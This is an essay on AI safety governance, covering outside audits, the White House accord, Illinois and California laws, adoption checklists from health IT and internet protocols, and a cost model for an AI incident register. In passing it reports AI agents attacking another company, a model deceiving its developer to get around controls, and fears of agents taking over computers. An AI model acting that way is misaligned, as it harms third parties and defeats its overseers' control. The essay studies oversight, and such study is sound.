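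Companies can also have an honest reason for secrecy. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report, and co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing what makes the company fast would help others speed up. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A company hiding something embarrassing could give the same explanation, so it matters that evaluators can challenge redactions publicly.

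Another weakness is how independent evaluation is funded. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to do this. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture itself while saying that pooled or government money would be better. An AI company can decline to renew an evaluator's contract, whereas American pilots send their reports to NASA, which the regulator pays and the pilots cannot dismiss.

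In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Amodei would partly agree, since he says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Since at least June, he has wanted a government agency that can block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

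### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

By December, governments had produced two sets of rules on outside checks, and they have opposite weaknesses. In the summer, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

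| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The six companies that signed | Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Who checks | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator, reporting to a committee of the board | An independent third party that the developer hires each year |
| What they check | Whether the company's controls and monitoring work as intended | Whether the developer complies with the law's rules on its safety framework |
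| From when | Signed in September 2026, with no deadline | 1 January 2028 for developers already covered |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

The accord gets closer to what the public wants to know. An auditor who checked whether OpenAI's monitoring worked as intended might have found the problem before July. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no testing method, so each company can decide how hard its test will be. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirement, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn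 the steps into law later, according to wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue a company for skipping its audit, according to Wilson Sonsini. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From then it protects whistleblowers, who might report a problem that an auditor would miss.

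The Illinois audit is narrower, because it covers whether a developer follows the law's rules on the framework it writes and publishes for itself. A developer could write an undemanding framework and pass easily. Mowshowitz says Anthropic already has one framework for California's similar law and a separate policy that it treats as the real one. If that became common, auditors might approve documents that had little to do with how a company worked, which would be another case of decoupling.

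The $1 million penalty is also small. It is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered, and the six-week delay in the invented example cost 3,000 times as much. The fine should be enough to make a company hire an auditor, since audits are cheap for companies this large, but it would not persuade the company to delay a valuable model.

Under both schemes, the company chooses who checks it. DLA Piper (2026) mentions a Virginia law on independent verification organisations, but it only requires officials to study such a system. Argil's co-founder, Brivael Le Pogam, worried instead about the regulator in Amodei's proposals. He told readers to ask who would oversee it, and warned that costly rules could protect the companies that can afford lawyers. The Illinois revenue threshold partly addresses his concerns by exempting small developers from the audit.

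### How far medical records are a guide

The original contracts for England's National Programme for IT covered 5,643 GP practices, but only six companies signed the White House accord. Six chief executives can meet in one room, which should make agreement much easier, as it probably was in Estonia and Denmark. Each company can also quickly see whether the others are keeping their promises about releases, but it can't see what happens in their training.

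But one AI company that refuses a safeguard matters far more than one medical practice that refuses to share its records. If five out of six practices share their records, about five-sixths of patients can benefit. Everyone is still exposed, though, if one developer in six lacks a safeguard that stops its agents attacking other companies. High adoption can therefore leave much of this kind of risk in place, and the accord does not bind any developer in China.

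AI companies also often invent the safeguards they use. A developer that builds a monitoring program knows how its systems work and can tell how much the program will slow them down. That makes it less likely to repeat the mistake made with MYCIN, whose designers did not have to type in the data on a busy ward. It is also less likely to meet the kind of resistance England met from GPs, because nobody outside the company has to give anything up.

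The company that would have to use a safeguard usually also judges whether it is needed. In November, Anthropic decided that its new Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed the company's threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* because METR had just estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which Mowshowitz thinks was reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had set the threshold itself, whereas a hospital that rejected a record system had not written the test that the system failed.

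AI companies change their practices much faster than health services do. If the single patient record arrives on time in 2030, it will have taken 32 years from Blair's speech. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and delayed a model in November. A company that wants a safeguard can have it running within weeks, but it can remove the safeguard just as quickly if it changes its mind. In September, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet. Illinois's first audits are due about 15 months after he wrote that, which would be quick for a hospital system. His forecast may be wrong, but if it is right, the audits may come too late.

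The comparison with medical records is weakest where AI safety has no working solution to adopt. Engineers in 1998 could do most of the separate jobs that a shared medical record required, but nobody yet knows how to reliably supervise a thousand cooperating AI agents. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose results Greenblatt described as often wrong or overconfident. He also said that the field lacked "good approaches for understanding/overseeing" AI when many agents work together.

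None of the four explanations for unused solutions applies to a safeguard that nobody has invented. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it may have had no dependable way to keep the model within its limits, and so no safe choice but to withhold it. Amodei thinks a general pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment research. Where no adequate safeguard exists, a law requiring the best available one would achieve little, but a delay might help if researchers used the time to find a better one.

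## Can one tell in advance whether a safeguard will be adopted?

Inventing a better AI safeguard could take years, so it would help to know beforehand whether companies are likely to use it. Researchers have published checklists for this purpose in other fields. Two of the best known cover health technology and the internet.

### Two checklists

Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017) based the health checklist in *Beyond Adoption* on 28 earlier frameworks and on six British programmes that they followed for up to three years. Several of the programmes struggled. In one, a social care organisation offered satellite trackers to people with cognitive impairment who tended to wander from home. Staff judged 11 people suitable and seven agreed, but only three were still using a tracker at the end of the 18-month study. Alarm buttons worn around the neck did much better. They came with an established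 call centre and local care team, and usually relied on relatives who could respond.

The resulting framework is called NASSS, for nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. It has seven domains, each with one or more questions that the user answers by grading the project simple, complicated or complex. A complicated project has many parts but people can plan for them, while the parts of a complex project keep changing each other, so nobody can predict the result. The table shows one shortened question from each domain, with its grades.

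| Domain | Simple | Complicated | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness or condition | Well understood | Partly understood | Poorly understood or high risk |
| Technology | Dependable, works by itself | Not yet fully compatible with other systems | Depends on close links to complex systems |
| Value | Clear benefit at a reasonable cost | Benefit unknown or disputed | May well be unsafe, useless or unaffordable |
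| Users | Staff roles stay the same | Staff need new skills | Staff fear for their jobs or professional identity |
| Organisation | One, with enough money | Several in partnership | Several with conflicting aims |
| Wider context | Rules and funding in place | Rules under negotiation | Legal problems or organised opposition |
| Change over time | Easy to adapt | Limited room to adapt | Serious barriers to adapting |

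Greenhalgh and colleagues found that complicated programmes were difficult but possible to introduce, while programmes that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became a normal part of care.

The internet engineers' checklist is shorter. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, wrote it for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical design. A protocol is a set of rules that computers follow to exchange data, and Thaler and Aboba counted one as successful if it met its original goals and spread widely. They examined eight cases and concluded that two things mattered most at the start:

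- The protocol meets a real need, ideally with a clear gain for every organisation that has to change something.
- Early adopters benefit even if the rest of the internet does not join them.

Of the two invented safeguards for ten firms, the filter fails on the first point and the warning service on the second.

Technical quality had little effect on early success. WEP, an early form of encryption for wireless networks, had serious security flaws but still spread widely, because there was no alternative and each network's owner could switch it on alone and benefit. Multicast, which lets a broadcaster send one copy of a video to many viewers, was very efficient in many respects. But every router between the broadcaster and a viewer had to support it, and it never caught on across the wider internet.

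### Explaining or predicting?

Greenhalgh has repeatedly questioned prediction. In their 2008 study of the Summary Care Record, Greenhalgh and colleagues called complex changes to health services "inherently unpredictable" and said they aimed to interpret events, not forecast them. Their 2017 framework was more ambitious, since they wanted it to help predict success, but they did not think anyone could say firmly which of its elements would be decisive in a particular case.

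By 2020 the group wanted tools that managers could use before a project began. In *The NASSS-CAT Tools for Understanding, Guiding, Monitoring, and Researching Technology Implementation Projects*, Greenhalgh, Maylor and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that NASSS had been designed for academic analysis and turned it into questionnaires and interview guides. Early results suggested that these could identify the conflicts holding up a project but could not always help resolve them.

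The six original programmes are not evidence that NASSS predicts well, because they helped to shape it. Colleagues tried a late draft on ten more and found it helpful, but it could be helpful without predicting accurately. Forecasts of failure are also easy to get right when most programmes fail. If only 10 of every 100 health technology programmes become routine, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time, so a useful checklist has to identify the 10 that succeed.

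Few researchers have tried to test whether adoption can be predicted. Shin, Hamovitch and colleagues (2025), in *The NASSS (Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread and Sustainability) framework use over time*, found 57 studies that had applied the framework by the end of 2022. Of these, 33 used it to look back at a project, eight during one and 15 beforehand. Even those 15 used it to inform a design rather than to record a forecast and check it later.

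*A Patient-Driven Mobile Health Innovation in Cystic Fibrosis Care* (Mazzocato, Luckhaus and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. It compares nine clinics that had offered the same Swedish app, which people with cystic fibrosis use to record symptoms and send reports to their clinic. Peak use ranged from 16% of patients at one clinic to 95% at another. Use tended to be lower where staff saw more complexity in the app's value, in the changes it required of people or in the organisation of care. But the researchers assessed complexity through interviews, when most of the clinics had already had the app for seven years, so staff who had seen it fail may have described it as complex for that reason.

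The internet checklist has better statistical evidence behind it. Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin (2015), in *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?*, looked for patterns in a large collection of protocol specifications. New protocols did best when they added value to existing ones. Among new protocols for applications and for transporting data between computers, extensions meant to improve security were the most likely to fail, which is discouraging for anyone who designs safeguards.

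McQuistin and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, built on this work with 155 specifications that experts had already labelled as successes or failures. They hid one specification at a time, fitted a statistical model to the other 154 and used it to predict whether the hidden one had succeeded. Given a random success and a random failure, their best model would rank the success higher about 84% of the time, compared with 62% for a model using only the earlier study's measures and 50% for guessing. Protocols that required changes only at the two ends of a connection did better than those that might require changes across the whole internet, as Thaler and Aboba would expect.

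Still, 84% is probably too high for a real forecast. One of the strongest predictors was how often other specifications cited a protocol in the year after its publication, which nobody could have known when it was published. McQuistin and colleagues also chose measures partly by how much each improved the score. A simpler version of their model, built without that step, scored 72%.

### A shared register of AI incidents

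Suppose a government regulator sets up a voluntary register of AI safety incidents. Whenever a model causes harm or gets past its limits, its developer can describe what happened so that others can avoid the same mistake. The two checklists, together with Markus's comparison of who controls data before and after a new system, suggest six things to ask about it:

- **Who gains?** Mostly other developers and the public.
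- **Who loses control?** The managers and lawyers who currently decide what outsiders learn about an incident, and when.
- **Who does the work?** Safety staff at the company that had the incident, probably while they are still dealing with it.
- **What happens to the first to report?** It looks more dangerous than rivals that have kept quiet.
- **Who holds the data?** The regulator.
- **Who may punish?** The same regulator, and the courts if victims sue.

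The technology would be simple by NASSS standards, since the register is little more than a form and a database. But the register is complex in at least two other domains. Developers do not agree on what counts as an incident, so the problem is poorly understood, and the organisations involved are competitors with conflicting aims. The register also fails both of Thaler and Aboba's main tests, because a company that reports gains little and the first to report gains least. Both checklists therefore suggest the register would contain little beyond what newspapers have already published.

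An example with invented figures shows what might change this. Six developers each have one incident a year worth reporting. Filing a report costs a developer $50,000 in staff time and, on average, $2 million in lawsuits, penalties and lost business that it would have avoided by staying silent. Each of the other five saves $500,000 by learning from the report. The report therefore costs the developer that files it $2.05 million and saves the others $2.5 million in total, so the six gain overall even though the one that files it loses money.

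| Design of the register | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, anyone can read it | $2.05 million | Nothing | Nobody reports |
| Voluntary, only companies that report can read it | $2.05 million | $0.5 million in missed warnings per other member | Works only if all six join |
| The same, but legal protection cuts the $2 million to $0.4 million | $0.45 million | $0.5 million in missed warnings per other member | Grows once one company has joined |
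| Compulsory, anyone can read it, with a $1 million fine and half of all omissions discovered | $2.05 million | $0.5 million | Companies report only what they cannot hide |
| Compulsory, with the same fine and legal protection | $0.45 million | $0.5 million | Companies report |

The last forecast depends on how often the regulator catches offenders. If it discovered only 40% of omissions, staying silent would cost $400,000 on average and would again be cheaper.

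An AI register could provide protection by changing its custodian to one like NASA, which handles American pilots' reports and removes their names. But removing names would work less well with six developers than with many thousands of pilots. Anyone in the industry would recognise a report about hundreds of agents attacking another company, even without a name. A custodian also can't stop victims from suing. A new custodian alone might therefore reduce the $2 million to, say, $1.5 million, and a voluntary register would still need at least four members before a fifth had reason to join.

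### What the law required by December 2026

The EU and California have made some reporting compulsory. The EU's AI Act has required it for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. California's requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days for companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
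| Who holds the reports | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can punish | The Commission, since August 2026 | The state attorney general |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Published totals | No date set in the Act | Annual summaries from January 2027 |

Under SB 53, California separates the body that receives reports from the one that punishes, as American aviation does. The law also protects employees who warn about serious dangers and exempts incident reports from public records requests. But the emergency office that receives the reports may pass them to other state agencies, and companies get no immunity for what they disclose. California is therefore closest to the fourth design in the invented example, in which companies report what they cannot hide.

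The forecast for the EU is more favourable because its fines can be much larger. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million. Even a 1% chance of such a fine would cost the company $3 million on average, more than the $2.05 million cost of reporting. The forecast holds only if companies believe the Commission would impose a fine of that size.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the attack. The EU's code is broader. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and it gives companies five days to report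 one after learning that their model was involved.

A reporting deadline that starts when the company finds out is reasonable, but it rewards poor monitoring. OpenAI, for example, traced the July attack to its own agents only after the victim had gone public. No rule can make a developer report something it hasn't noticed, and the invented figures don't account for this obstacle.

Voluntary schemes look roughly as one would expect from the checklists. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories and submissions from outsiders. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, up 56% from 2023, but that count depends partly on how much journalists cover AI. Leading developers agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This arrangement resembles the register that only members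 can read, and outsiders can't tell how much the developers share.

Developers do publish some bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic have issued reports on criminals and state-backed hackers who misused their models. These reports help other companies, but they also make the developer look vigilant, and the wrongdoer is someone else. Reporting that its own model escaped its controls is a harder test of a developer's willingness to publish bad news.

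This comparison is not a fair test of the checklists, because anyone applying them in December 2026 already knows the rules and has heard about the attack. A fair test needs a forecast about something still unknown. The forecast here is that, without legal protection, developers will report little to California that outsiders have not already discovered.

### What would show the forecast wrong

California's first annual summary could provide early evidence. If it includes dozens of incidents and the press has covered only a few that meet the legal definition, companies are reporting far more than the forecast implies. A very low total would be harder to interpret because the definition is narrow and few incidents may have qualified.

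Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal records could make a better comparison. If they found 20 incidents that met the definition, and the company had reported 18 of them before anyone else knew, the forecast would be wrong for that company. However, a company that lets evaluators in may be more open than most.

If a government gave companies immunity for promptly reporting incidents and the number of reports did not rise over the next two years, fear of punishment was probably not the main obstacle. Companies might be failing to detect incidents, or might have few to report. Evaluators' records could help show which explanation is right.

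The strongest evidence against the forecast would be several rival developers regularly reporting their own near misses (failures that harmed nobody and no outsider would have discovered) to a voluntary register. They would be taking on the burden of reporting without any legal requirement or protection. Thaler and Aboba advise waiting five to ten years before judging that a typical protocol has failed, but a handful of such reports in 2027 would cast doubt on this forecast.
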